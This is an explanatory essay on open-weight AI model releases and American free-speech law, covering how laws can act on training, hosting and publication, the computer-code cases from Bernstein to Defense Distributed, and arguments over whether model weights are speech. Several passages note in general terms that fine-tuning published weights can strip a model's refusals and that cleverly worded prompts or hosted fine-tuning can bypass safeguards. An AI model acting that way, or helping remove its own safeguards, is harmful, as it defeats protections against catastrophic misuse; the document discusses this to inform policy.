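# Open-Weight AI Models, Free Speech Law and the Gap in Catastrophic-Risk Rules

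## What is an open-weight release, and at which points can a law act on a model?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone can download, run and change because its developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Meta helped popularise the practice for large language models with Llama in 2023. OpenAI and Google now publish open-weight models too, but they keep their most capable systems on servers they control (Krywko, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, 2026). Recent releases are very large. In November 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro, the biggest open model by number of weights according to People's Daily (*China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem*, 2026). Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion weights according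 to Slashdot (*Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'*, 2026).

Once the weights are public, a developer can no longer see or stop what people do with them, which worries people who study catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. An American law that forbade publication would face the objection that it censors speech. Legislators can avoid much of that dispute with a speech-cautious law, which regulates how companies train and host models, or what people do with them, but does not restrict publication.

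### Weights, source code and object code

A language model converts text into numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic and converts the result back into text. The main operation in each layer is to multiply a list of incoming numbers, x, by a grid of numbers, W. The model then applies a simple fixed function to the product, Wx. The entries of W start out more or less random. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts every entry slightly until the predictions are good. The final entries are the model's weights, which engineers also call parameters.

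A model's weights fit in an ordinary computer file. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 116.8 billion weights for the larger of two models that the company published in August 2025. OpenAI compressed most of them to 4.25 bits each, so the file takes up 60.8 gibibytes and the model runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip. Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights in a 1.56-terabyte file (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026).

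Source code is a program as people write and read it. A compiler translates it into object code, the instructions that a processor carries out. Weights differ from both. No programmer wrote them, and even a specialist cannot tell what the model will do by reading them. They are data on which a separate program, the inference code, performs arithmetic, not instructions that a processor carries out. Anyone with the weights, the model's architecture and the technical background can write inference code or adapt what is already available, according to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). The difference from source code matters in law because *Bernstein*, the 1990s encryption case behind much of the argument that code is speech, concerned source code that programmers could read.

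"Open-weight" is also narrower than "open source". According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data, and some attach restrictive licences. Under Kimi K3's licence, a company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. Such terms matter to a cloud company but do little to stop someone planning a crime. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by NTIA, part of the US Commerce Department, acknowledges that use restrictions in AI licences can be hard to enforce.

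### What a download allows

A person who uses a hosted model never gets a copy of the weights. The model runs on servers that its developer or a cloud company controls, and the user sends requests through an app or an API, an interface that lets one program call another. Some hosts also sell fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. Even then, the customer's examples pass through the host's system, and the altered model stays there.

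Anyone with a model's weights can fine-tune it on any material, run it without a host's filters, study its internal workings, and share copies. Much of this is valuable. A hospital can use a model without sending patient records to another company, speakers of a small language can adapt a model that no large developer would adapt for them, and some safety research needs direct access to the weights. But people can also use fine-tuning to remove the model's refusals.

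Hosted models can also be misused. Anyone who can send queries can sometimes get around a refusal with a cleverly worded prompt, and NTIA notes that customers have also used hosted fine-tuning to bypass safeguards. But the host may notice the misuse and can then close the account or repair the filter. When a model runs on a user's own machine, there is no host to notice or respond.

### From training to modification: the case of Kimi K3

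Kimi K3 is a convenient example because Moonshot hosted it first and published its weights ten days later. American law could not have governed its training in Beijing, which affects how much any American rule can achieve, but a developer in California would go through the same stages.

During training, the developer controls the data, the size of the model and the hardware. A law that acts at this stage has only one party to regulate, and that party is easy to identify because training takes so much computing power. Even the much smaller gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours of chip time to train. The law could require developers to report large training runs, adopt a written safety plan, or keep dangerous technical material out of the training data. OpenAI has already done a version of the last of these by filtering hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the gpt-oss data.

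After training and before the first customer gets access, the developer still controls who can use the model. Companies test their models during this period, as Amazon (2026) did when it tried Ergo on tasks from its own businesses, ranging from retail to chip design. At this point, a law could require developers to test for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Theft would have much the same effect as publication, except that no one would have judged the model safe to publish. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft, but they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

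Moonshot opened K3 to customers on 17 July 2026. Three days later it stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. The episode shows how much control a host has over access. A host can check who its customers are, filter what they ask and what the model answers, watch for patterns of abuse, shut out an offender and withdraw a faulty version. A law can require any of these measures, but they all depend on the developer keeping control of the interface between user and model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) puts this point at the centre of its guidance for developers. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models.

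On 27 July Moonshot posted the weights. Developers across the world could then download, run and adapt the model, according to the company statement in Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Until the upload, the developer alone decides whether to release the weights, and a law could forbid the release, require a permit, or require tests and a waiting period first. Z.AI voluntarily followed a similar sequence with its model GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings, the company then widened access through an API, and it published the full weights only after it had completed its safety evaluations. A statute requiring the same sequence would place a condition on publishing, which raises constitutional problems.

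After the upload, anyone who holds a copy of the model controls that copy. Seven companies were offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day of release, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Each has a host's powers over its own copy, so a law on hosting can reach it if it does business within the jurisdiction. Publication therefore does not end all control, because many customers will go on renting access from a company and never download the model. Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, reports that customers can likewise use Ergo on Amazon's cloud service Bedrock or download the weights from the distribution site Hugging Face and run it on their own hardware.

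To reach people who take the second route, a law has to act at other points. It could address those who modify models and redistribute them, the sites that host the files, or the harmful act itself. It could also act further along, for example by requiring companies that synthesise DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse a published model into four levels, from ordinary users who change nothing to organisations with resources comparable to a developer's, and they stress how the levels interact. One professional team can remove the safeguards and republish the model, and ordinary users then need only download it. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear whether the original developer, the team or the user should answer for the harm in that case.

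### Why publication runs one way

A developer that hosts a model can later publish its weights, but it cannot withdraw them once they are public, so Tse and colleagues call open-weight releases "one-directional." Hugging Face or GitHub can delete a file, and Bengio and colleagues think this puts a real barrier in front of casual bad actors. However, copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere remain. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7b through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users fetch pieces of a file from one another, so there is no central site to send a takedown request to.

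A developer also cannot fix copies of a model that people have already downloaded. If a company hosts its model and finds that it gives usable advice on a pathogen, it can change the model for every customer at once. A developer that has published the weights can only release a new version and hope that people switch, and those with bad intentions have no reason to. OpenAI acknowledged that once the gpt-oss weights were out, determined attackers could fine-tune them for harm and the company could not add protections or revoke access.

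Large models are somewhat easier for the law to reach. NTIA observed that large and heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, where legal demands are more effective. The smaller gpt-oss model runs on an ordinary laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3's file, by simple division, would fill about twenty 80-gigabyte chips, and running the model takes additional memory, so most people who run it will rent the hardware. But the file fits on one hard drive, so people can keep it until hardware gets cheaper.

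To prevent a dangerous release, a legislature therefore has to act before the upload, and American courts are most suspicious of rules that apply at that stage.

### Free-speech law in outline

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts government, so Moonshot can keep its weights secret and Hugging Face can delete a file without normally raising a constitutional question. A court reviewing a government rule first decides whether the rule regulates speech or conduct. The Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024), an overview for members of Congress, explains that speech includes creating and distributing expression as well as the words themselves, and extends to acts that plainly communicate something, such as burning a flag in protest. A law aimed at conduct that expresses nothing may not face First Amendment review. The government then has to show at most a rational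 basis for the law, which it usually can.

A legislature's label does not decide whether a law regulates speech or conduct. In the Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), Colorado defended its ban on conversion therapy for minors as a regulation of professional conduct. Eight of the nine justices held that the ban, as applied to a counsellor who only talked with her clients, regulated speech according to the viewpoint it expressed. A law that mostly governs conduct still faces close review in any case where it restricts the content of speech. The ruling left room for laws that burden speech incidentally, for instance by restricting expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to what it expresses. Whether a rule on weights is such a law depends on whether weights are speech and which aspect of them the rule targets.

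If a law restricts speech, courts usually apply one of two tests. Strict scrutiny generally covers laws that single out speech for its subject or message. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest, which can include national security, by the least restrictive means available, and it rarely succeeds. Intermediate scrutiny generally covers content-neutral laws, including those that regulate an activity that mixes speech and conduct. The interest need only be important, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Governments win more often under this test, though the Congressional Research Service still calls it a high bar. Under either test the harm must be real and not conjectural, which is a serious obstacle for rules about catastrophes that have not happened.

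Prior restraint is a separate objection, based on when the law acts. A prior restraint forbids expression in advance or makes it depend on official permission, whereas later punishment, such as a libel suit, attaches consequences afterwards. The classic example of prior restraint is English press licensing, which expired in 1695. Printers and presses needed a licence, and nothing could be published without the approval of church or state. Partly because of that history, the Supreme Court applies a "heavy presumption" against any system of prior restraint, a phrase quoted in *Freedom of Expression in the United States*, a primer from the CECC, a US government commission.

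Some commentators see little difference between blocking publication and punishing it afterward. The legal scholar Michael Meyerson, who considered the doctrine of prior restraint in danger, reported that respected commentators had come to regard it as a "distinction without a difference". The Supreme Court has also not explained how the presumption against prior restraints fits with strict and intermediate scrutiny. For weights, though, the distinction has practical consequences. A fine after publication may deter the next developer, but it doesn't retrieve the copies already released. A permit requirement could stop the first copy from getting out, and it looks much like the licensing of presses.

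A law written to avoid restricting speech avoids the dilemma by leaving the developer free to publish the model's weights. It can still regulate the training run, the months of internal use and every company that sells access to the model from its servers. What does such a law leave uncovered?

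## What did Bernstein and the later computer-code cases decide?

A developer challenging a ban on publishing weights would start from a few cases about computer code, which involved encryption programs, a tool for unlocking DVDs and files for printing guns. The judges decided less than the common summary, "code is speech", suggests, and the best-known opinion lost its legal force within five months of its release.

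### Snuffle and the export licence

Daniel Bernstein wrote the encryption program Snuffle as a doctoral student in mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley. American export rules then classed most encryption software as a munition, but they did not cover one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a fixed-length output from which nobody can recover the input. Bernstein thought the distinction absurd, because a programmer could easily build an encryption system around a hash function, and he wrote Snuffle to show how. Judge Fletcher (1999) later noted in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* that this made the program partly a political statement.

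Bernstein described his encryption method in an academic paper and in two C programs, one to encrypt and one to decrypt. The code fills fewer than four printed pages. It leaves out the hash function, so a user would have to add one and compile the result before encrypting a message.

In June 1992 Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish Snuffle. The department replied that he did, because Snuffle was a "defense article". "Export" included disclosing technical data to a foreigner inside the United States, so Bernstein believed that he could not teach Snuffle, present it at a conference or post it online without permission. The next year he asked about five items separately, including the paper and some instructions in plain English, and the department said all five were defence articles. He sued in February 1995. Four months later the department wrote that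 it had only ever meant the two programs. In the first ruling in the case, *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it "disquieting" that officials had apparently treated an academic paper as a defence article for nearly two years and changed their minds only after he sued.

### The district court rulings of 1996 and 1997

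In that first ruling, in April 1996, Patel rejected the government's request to dismiss the suit. The government had argued that source code was conduct, because its purpose was to make a computer do something. Bernstein would then have to show that the conduct carried a message, as the Supreme Court requires of people who burn flags. Patel reasoned that in the flag cases the Court asked how expressive an act was only after finding that it was an act and not words. She considered Snuffle to be words, in a language that a community of people understood, and saw no meaningful difference between a programming language and German or French. She added that even object code works as a language, since it carries the content of the source program in translated form. The appeals judges later declined to say the same of object code.

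Eight months later, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, Patel (1996) ruled on the licensing scheme itself and held the licensing requirement for encryption software unconstitutional. The government had defended the scheme as content-neutral, but Patel answered that this misunderstood the law on licensing. If speakers need an official's permission, and the rules put no real limits on the official's discretion or on how long a decision can take, the official can favour some speakers over others or silence them by delay, whatever the purpose of the rule. She also found that national security did not by itself justify the restraint, citing the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing classified material on that ground.

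By then President Clinton had ordered the transfer of non-military encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which issued its own licensing scheme. Under the new rules, a printed book containing encryption source code needed no licence, but the same code on a floppy disk did. Bernstein amended his complaint, and in August 1997 Patel struck down the Commerce rules too. She ordered the department to stop enforcing them, but the courts suspended her order while the government appealed.

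### The 1999 appeals ruling

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, affirmed Patel's judgment by two votes to one on 6 May 1999. The majority held that Snuffle's source code was expression and, separately, that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint without adequate procedure. A later challenger would need to win both points.

In deciding whether source code was expressive, Fletcher relied on how cryptographers used it. Bernstein had filed declarations from experts who said they wrote code to convey ideas to one another, much as economists use graphs. The computer scientist Harold Abelson gave the example of an ancient method for finding the square root of X, which starts with a guess y and repeatedly replaces it with the average of y and X/y until the guess is good enough. For the square root of 10, a first guess of 3 becomes 3.17 after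 one round, close to the true value of about 3.16. The definition of a square root does not explain how to calculate one, but a few lines of code can state this procedure exactly.

The government did not seriously dispute that cryptographers used code this way. It argued that source code, unlike a recipe or a blueprint, can control a machine without telling the user anything, and that the rules targeted only this function. Fletcher answered that source code cannot control a computer until somebody compiles it, and that programmers also write it for people to read. More importantly, she rejected the idea that even slight functionality removes constitutional protection. Computers would soon obey spoken commands, she wrote, and that should not give the government power to license speech.

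She also limited the holding. She expressed no opinion on object code, because Snuffle did not involve any and neither side had submitted evidence of expressive uses for it in cryptography. She said that much software is surely not expressive. Her conclusion therefore concerned source code in cryptography, and it rested on evidence that the government had left almost unanswered.

Fletcher objected to the licensing scheme as a prior restraint because officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, they had no deadline once an application went to the President, and no court could review the decision. She did not decide whether the rules were content-based, or whether they would pass strict or intermediate scrutiny. She also did not say that a licensing scheme with clear criteria, short deadlines and access to a court would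 fail. The government had not argued that publication would directly and immediately endanger national security, a danger that the Supreme Court has suggested could justify a prior restraint in very rare cases.

The remedy went further than the majority's reasoning. The government wanted to keep its rules in force for object code and encryption devices. The majority said it could not separate those parts without rewriting the regulations line by line, so it upheld Patel's whole declaration.

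Judge Myron Bright joined the majority because programmers communicate with one another in source code. He also thought the dissent had merit, and he suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

The dissenter, Judge Thomas Nelson, accepted that academics like Bernstein sometimes use code to express ideas. But he thought encryption source code was mainly a tool for building an encryption machine, and that turning it into object code took only a few keystrokes. He reasoned that most people who download such code want to keep their messages secret, not read the code, so exporting it was not commonly associated with expression in the way that picketing or handing out leaflets is. In Nelson's view, Bernstein therefore could not have the regulations struck down on their face, for everyone. Bernstein could still argue that they were unconstitutional as applied to his own academic work,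 and Nelson thought he might well have a claim.

The judges were therefore closer on Snuffle than the split vote suggests. They disagreed mostly about whether one academic's expressive use was reason to strike down a rule that mainly affected people who wanted working software. The same disagreement recurs in the later cases.

### How the case ended

The government asked for a rehearing before a larger panel of Ninth Circuit judges. The court granted it on 30 September 1999, according to *Bernstein v. United States*, Bernstein's online list of the case documents. The order withdrew the May opinion, which therefore never became binding precedent, even in California. In January 2000, before the rehearing could take place, the government added what Bernstein's website, cr.yp.to, calls "a big exception to the regulations". Bernstein then asked the appeals court to send the case back so that the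 district court could examine the new rules, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that publicised the suit. The Ninth Circuit sent the case back in April 2000.

Bernstein filed a new complaint against the revised rules in January 2002, and the two sides argued it that October. At the hearing a Justice Department lawyer, Tony Coppolino, said that the government would not enforce several parts of the regulations. For example, researchers collaborating at conferences would not have to email officials every time they changed an algorithm. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), a blog post that reproduces Bernstein's announcement of 15 October 2003, quotes Patel's order. She relied on these assurances, dismissed the suit without deciding whether the current rules were constitutional, and wrote that Bernstein could return if he faced "a concrete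 threat of enforcement". McCullagh (2003) reported the same for CNET that day. Some later accounts mention a settlement, and others say that the court dismissed the case as moot once the rules had changed, but the contemporary record supports neither version.

Bernstein's website describes this as a dismissal for lack of ripeness, meaning the dispute was not yet concrete enough to decide, whereas a moot dispute has already ended. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, says the court entered judgment for the government in July 2003 because Bernstein lacked standing. The date and the label differ, but a lack of standing and a lack of ripeness both reflect the absence of a real threat to the plaintiff. In all of these accounts, Bernstein was free to carry on and no court had ruled on the rules then in force.

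In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) discussed the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion at length and called it "nonetheless illuminating" before adopting a different test.

### Karn, Junger and Corley

While Patel was considering Snuffle, a federal court in Washington heard a challenge to the same State Department rules. Philip Karn, an engineer, had asked the department about exporting *Applied Cryptography*, Bruce Schneier's textbook, which prints encryption source code. The department said he could export the book freely but needed a licence to export a floppy disk containing the same code. In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), the judge assumed that the code on the disk was protected speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and ruled for the government. The appeals court sent the case back to the lower court after control of encryption exports moved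 to the Commerce Department.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. The Commerce Department told him that his textbook needed no licence but his programs did. The district court ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that people overwhelmingly export such code to transfer a function, not to communicate an idea.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000) the Sixth Circuit reversed, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas about programming. The judges compared it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but which musicians use to communicate. On Krause's reading, this went further than the Ninth Circuit had. Fletcher had looked for evidence that people in the field really used such code expressively, but for the Sixth Circuit it was enough that programmers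 could. The code's function mattered only when a court applied intermediate scrutiny, and the Sixth Circuit sent the case back for that step without saying whether the export rules would pass. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* points out that the ruling became the leading American authority on encryption code after Patel dismissed Bernstein's suit.

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a Second Circuit case, concerned copyright law rather than export controls. The defendant had posted a program that decrypted DVDs, in both source code and object code. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans the distribution of such tools, and the defendant argued that the ban violated the First Amendment.

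The Second Circuit asked whom the code addressed. An earlier ruling of the same court, *Vartuli*, had dealt with two possibilities:

- **A programmer may communicate with a computer.** The First Amendment never protects this, because setting off a reaction in a machine is not speech, even if it is communication in some sense.
- **A programmer may communicate with a user of the program.** Protection then depends on whether the program conveys something to the user's mind. A person who only has to click a button so that the program can do its work does not turn it into speech.

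In *Corley*, the court also recognized that programmers communicate with each other through code. It treated both source code and object code as speech because a skilled person can learn something from either. It then applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the ban, reasoning that Congress had targeted the program's capacity to make a computer decrypt a DVD, a capacity the court did not consider speech.

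Of these cases, *Corley* came closest to approving a ban on publishing code. The defendant persuaded the court that object code can be speech, a question the *Bernstein* panel had left open, but still lost the case.

The law professor Kyle Langvardt has found that the government won whenever courts applied intermediate scrutiny to code, as they did in *Karn* and *Corley*. The finding does not cover *Junger*, where the Sixth Circuit chose that test without applying it, or Bernstein's victories, which rested on the rules about licensing. Two cases are a small sample, and both concerned code with one well-defined function. Still, a challenger who persuades a court that code is speech has little reason to expect to win if the law does not involve a licence and the court treats it as content-neutral.

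### The gun files and the New Jersey statute

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes computer files for making guns on a 3D printer. Its best-known design is the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. Other files cover parts and magazines for AR-15 rifles. The files include computer-aided design (CAD) files, which describe an object as a digital model, and computer-aided manufacturing (CAM) files, which the company says are ready for a 3D printer. There are also text files about how to assemble a gun and about federal firearms law.

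In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general ordered the company to stop publishing printable-gun files for use by the state's residents. That November the legislature made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone in New Jersey who is not registered or licensed as a gun manufacturer. The statute covers CAD files and "other code or instructions" stored as a digital model, if they "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or a gun part. Publishing the files online counts as distribution. The company took its files down and sold them on memory sticks and cards for a few months. In 2020 it resumed publishing online, with a screening system that blocks unlicensed people in New Jersey.

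The company sued in Texas and later in New Jersey, together with the Second Amendment Foundation, whose members wanted the files. The parties spent years arguing over which court should hear the dispute. The Texas court first dismissed the suit for lack of jurisdiction over New Jersey's attorney general, but the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, reversed. The Texas court then transferred the claims against the attorney general to New Jersey. In April 2022 a divided Fifth Circuit panel held that the transfer was an abuse of discretion and told the Texas court to ask for the case back. The New Jersey court refused more than once, and in December 2022 the Fifth Circuit conceded that it could "do no more".

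The Fifth Circuit was sympathetic to Defense Distributed in these rulings, but they concern venue and do not decide whether the files are speech. The New Jersey court reached that question first. It dismissed the complaint because the company had not explained what was expressive about its files, but it offered to let the company add the missing facts. The company declined and appealed to the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware.

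### What the Third Circuit held

The court ruled unanimously on 12 February 2026. Krause distinguished coverage, which means that the First Amendment applies and the government has to justify its rule, from protection, which means that the speaker wins. The earlier code cases were mostly about how demanding that justification should be, but Defense Distributed lost on coverage.

The Third Circuit agreed with the other appeals courts that the First Amendment can cover code. But it rejected the company's argument, made in the lower court, that all computer code is protected expression. It held that courts may not assume coverage, because code always has a function and is sometimes purely functional. The First Amendment does not cover code that has no expressive purpose, use or intent.

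Krause criticized *Junger*'s comparison of code to a musical score. Playing or composing music is always expressive, she wrote, but code can carry out a task without expressing anything. An act also isn't protected speech just because it could teach somebody something. A bank robbery could show people how to rob a bank, but nobody has a First Amendment right to commit one. If every program were speech, she reasoned, laws against spreading viruses and ransomware would face the same constitutional objection.

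The company also argued that its files were speech because they were information, and the Supreme Court had described creating and sharing information as speech. Krause read those cases more narrowly and found a closer comparison in rulings on aeronautical charts. Courts have treated a faulty chart as a defective product because pilots rely on charts much as they rely on a compass, but have treated a book about mushrooms as expression, even when readers relied on it.

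A court must now look at the facts of each use of code. Krause listed five considerations: the technical nature of the code, how people use it in context, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what it communicates, if anything. Under this test, source code does not automatically count as speech, and object code can count if somebody really uses it to convey an idea.

Defense Distributed's complaint fell short in two ways. First, it did not identify which of Defense Distributed's files the statute prohibited. A text file about the National Firearms Act, for instance, cannot program a printer, so the statute does not prohibit it. Second, the complaint did not explain what the technical files conveyed and to whom. Defense Distributed alleged only that they expressed "technical, scientific, artistic, and political matter" and had these values "in the abstract". A future plaintiff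 would need to identify the restricted files, explain their format, describe how people read or work with them, and state what ideas they convey and to whom. Bernstein's declarations from working cryptographers are a good model, and Snuffle might well have passed this test.

The court also rejected the claim that "may be used" was too vague for a criminal law. It held that whether a file can program a printer to make a gun is a question of fact, and the prosecution would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that it can.

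The judges did not decide whether files for printing guns are speech. They acknowledged that CAD and CAM files may not fit the categories of source code and object code, but went no further because the complaint had not explained the files well enough. Model weights may not fit those categories either. The judges also did not reach the level of scrutiny, content neutrality, overbreadth or prior restraint. New Jersey has therefore won without having to defend its statute under the First Amendment.

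### The Supreme Court petition

On 10 August 2026, the company and the foundation asked the Supreme Court to take the case. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Blackman and Flores (2026) ask whether the New Jersey court could keep a case that the Fifth Circuit wanted back. They also ask whether the First Amendment covers code that communicates something "without more", or covers it only if the plaintiff shows further signs of expressiveness.

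On the second question, they argue that the Third Circuit considered the code's function too early. They note that incitement and threats also have practical effects, yet the Supreme Court treats them as speech before asking when the government may punish them. They want courts to treat code as speech first too, and then ask when the government may regulate it, as the Sixth Circuit did. They add that the Third Circuit's approach disadvantages new technology, because a plaintiff may need something like expert testimony in the complaint before any court will consider the legal question.

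Blackman and Flores say the Third Circuit's decision clearly conflicts with *Junger* and breaks from a wider consensus. The Third Circuit did reject *Junger*'s reasoning by name, but the evidence for a consensus is weaker. Blackman and Flores cite *Green v. Department of Justice* (2022), in which the D.C. Circuit said that writing and communicating code counts as protected speech, but they acknowledge that First Amendment coverage was not in dispute there. *Corley* supports their argument about communication between programmers but weakens it for code addressed to a machine. Two weeks after the Third Circuit ruled, a federal district court in Florida called its new test persuasive in *CTRLPew v. Chiu* and denied temporary relief because the pleadings lacked the necessary facts.

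According to the docket in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), No. 26-184, New Jersey at first waived its right to reply. On 24 September the Court requested a response, which usually means that at least one justice wants to hear the other side before voting, though the Court still turns down most of these petitions. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, and the docket shows no later step. The Duke Center for Firearms Law's *SCOTUS Gun Watch 12/7/2026* (2026) summarises the firearms cases that the justices plan to discuss on 11 December and 8 January. None of the descriptions matches this petition, so it appears to be waiting for a date. Even if the justices take the case, they could decide only where it should be heard, without ruling on the question about code.

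### Where the law stands

For now, how far the First Amendment protects computer code depends on where somebody sues. In the Sixth Circuit, source code is protected, and its function affects only the strength of that protection. In the Second Circuit, code that one programmer sends to another is speech, whether it is source code or object code, but a law aimed at what the code does can survive. In the Third Circuit, a person who wants to publish code must plead facts showing expression before the government has to justify restricting it. The Fifth Circuit's rulings in the gun-file dispute do not settle how far code is protected.

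None of these courts held that the government may never restrict the publication of code. The judges in Bernstein struck down rules that gave officials almost unlimited discretion over whether code could be published. None of the judges had to decide, with evidence of the danger before them, whether a government could restrict a file because it might help cause a catastrophe.

Bernstein's case left no binding appellate ruling in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, where several of the largest American AI developers have their headquarters. A developer could cite the 1999 opinion for its reasoning, but a judge would be free to prefer Nelson's dissent.

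## Are model weights speech?

No American court appears to have ruled on whether published weights are speech, and Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, still called the question unclear at the end of October. The closest cases addressed other questions. In August, a federal judge ruled for Anthropic against the Pentagon, but that dispute was about retaliation against the company (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her son's suicide. The judge refused to dismiss the suit on First Amendment grounds, writing that the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". The case later settled (Barthold, *AI + 1A*, 2026). It concerned the text a model produces,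 and weights are further removed from what people read.

The argument has therefore been among lawyers and academics. It picked up in early 2024, when NTIA asked for public comments on open-weight models. A group led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla cited the code cases and warned the agency that export controls on publishing weights might violate the First Amendment. Several law professors disagreed.

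### Numbers that nobody writes or reads

*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) shows the Python source code for a toy model beside a list of its weights. Anyone with a basic knowledge of Python can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer cannot say what the numbers mean. In Rozenshtein's view, people use weights to run the model on a computer, not to communicate with one another.

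One answer is that weights do teach people something, since a researcher learns more about a model by having it than by reading a description. Rozenshtein borrows a reply from Orin Kerr, a law professor who criticised the *Junger* decision in a 2000 article. Kerr points out that the best way to explain how a new padlock works may be to hand one over and let the other person take it apart. By that standard, everything expresses information about itself, and the line between speech and conduct disappears. Krause relied on Kerr's article in the Third Circuit's gun-file case.

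The padlock example is a good answer to the argument that weights are speech because they show how the model works, but a weaker answer to the argument that they are speech because they hold information about other things, as an atlas does.

*AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, 2024) adds an argument about authorship in defence of SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor later vetoed. The Supreme Court has treated conduct as communication when someone intends to convey a particular message and the audience will probably understand it. The paper argues that weights fail both parts of this test, because a training algorithm sets the numbers and no human can read them. It also notes that developers do not know what their models will say. For example, ChatGPT can describe the mating behaviour of the western corn rootworm,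 which OpenAI's engineers presumably know nothing about.

In *Securing the Weights*, Trevino and Nikolich (2026) similarly argue that sharing weights is conduct, because weights are mainly functional and people do not use them as a medium of communication. They also note that security researchers describe weights as valuable assets that thieves might target. This adds little to their argument, because an unreleased film can also be a target for thieves and is still speech.

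These arguments have some weaknesses. Rozenshtein says that courts have avoided treating object code as protected expression, but the Second Circuit did treat it as speech in *Corley*. He also describes weights as instructions to a machine, but Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, objects that they are data. Paradis is right about the technology, but this may not help developers much, because courts have treated aeronautical charts, which are also data, as products.

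The authorship argument is stronger, but it depends on which human choices count as authorship. Developers don't pick a model's individual weights, just as photographers don't pick individual pixels, but they do choose the training material and decide how the model should behave. Paradis bases his argument on those choices.

### A language model as a curated compilation

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. It sent both cases back to the lower courts, but a majority explained how the First Amendment applies to a platform's feed. The majority said, in a passage that Paradis quotes, that "expressive activity includes presenting a curated compilation of speech originally created by others". A platform does not lose protection by using algorithms to curate.

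Paradis, a lawyer who also teaches at Columbia, applies this to language models in three steps:

1. The material that goes into a language model is almost entirely speech.
2. People decide what to include and how much each part should count, often with care, so that the model represents the world in a particular way. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC.
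3. If the ingredients are speech and choosing them is editorial judgement, nothing in current doctrine explains why the result should lose its protection once an algorithm has turned it into numbers.

He concludes that laws on the size, development or distribution of language models should face strict scrutiny. He adds that the Chinese government audits models' training data as well as their answers, so its officials evidently think the choice of data affects which ideas a model expresses.

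*Moody* supports the second step better than the third. People scrolling through a feed see the posts that the platform selected, in the order it chose, but people who download weights don't receive the training texts and can recover only passages that the model has memorised. The state laws in *Moody* also interfered with the selection itself, whereas a rule against releasing weights could leave the developer free to train on whatever it likes.

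Paradis also draws on copyright law, which protects a compilation because of how its maker selected and arranged the contents. But *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) suggests that copyright may not cover weights, because they don't clearly reflect human authorship the way object code does. The article leaves the First Amendment question open and notes that copyright and First Amendment law may require different amounts of human control, so copyright doesn't settle the question for either side.

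### Does it matter that weights need decoding?

Paradis has a good reply to the objection that weights are unreadable: nearly all electronic speech is unreadable until a machine decodes it. Nobody can hear a song by looking at the pits on a compact disc, and a digital photograph is a list of numbers until software turns it into a picture. If speech had to be readable in raw form, the First Amendment would not cover a music file.

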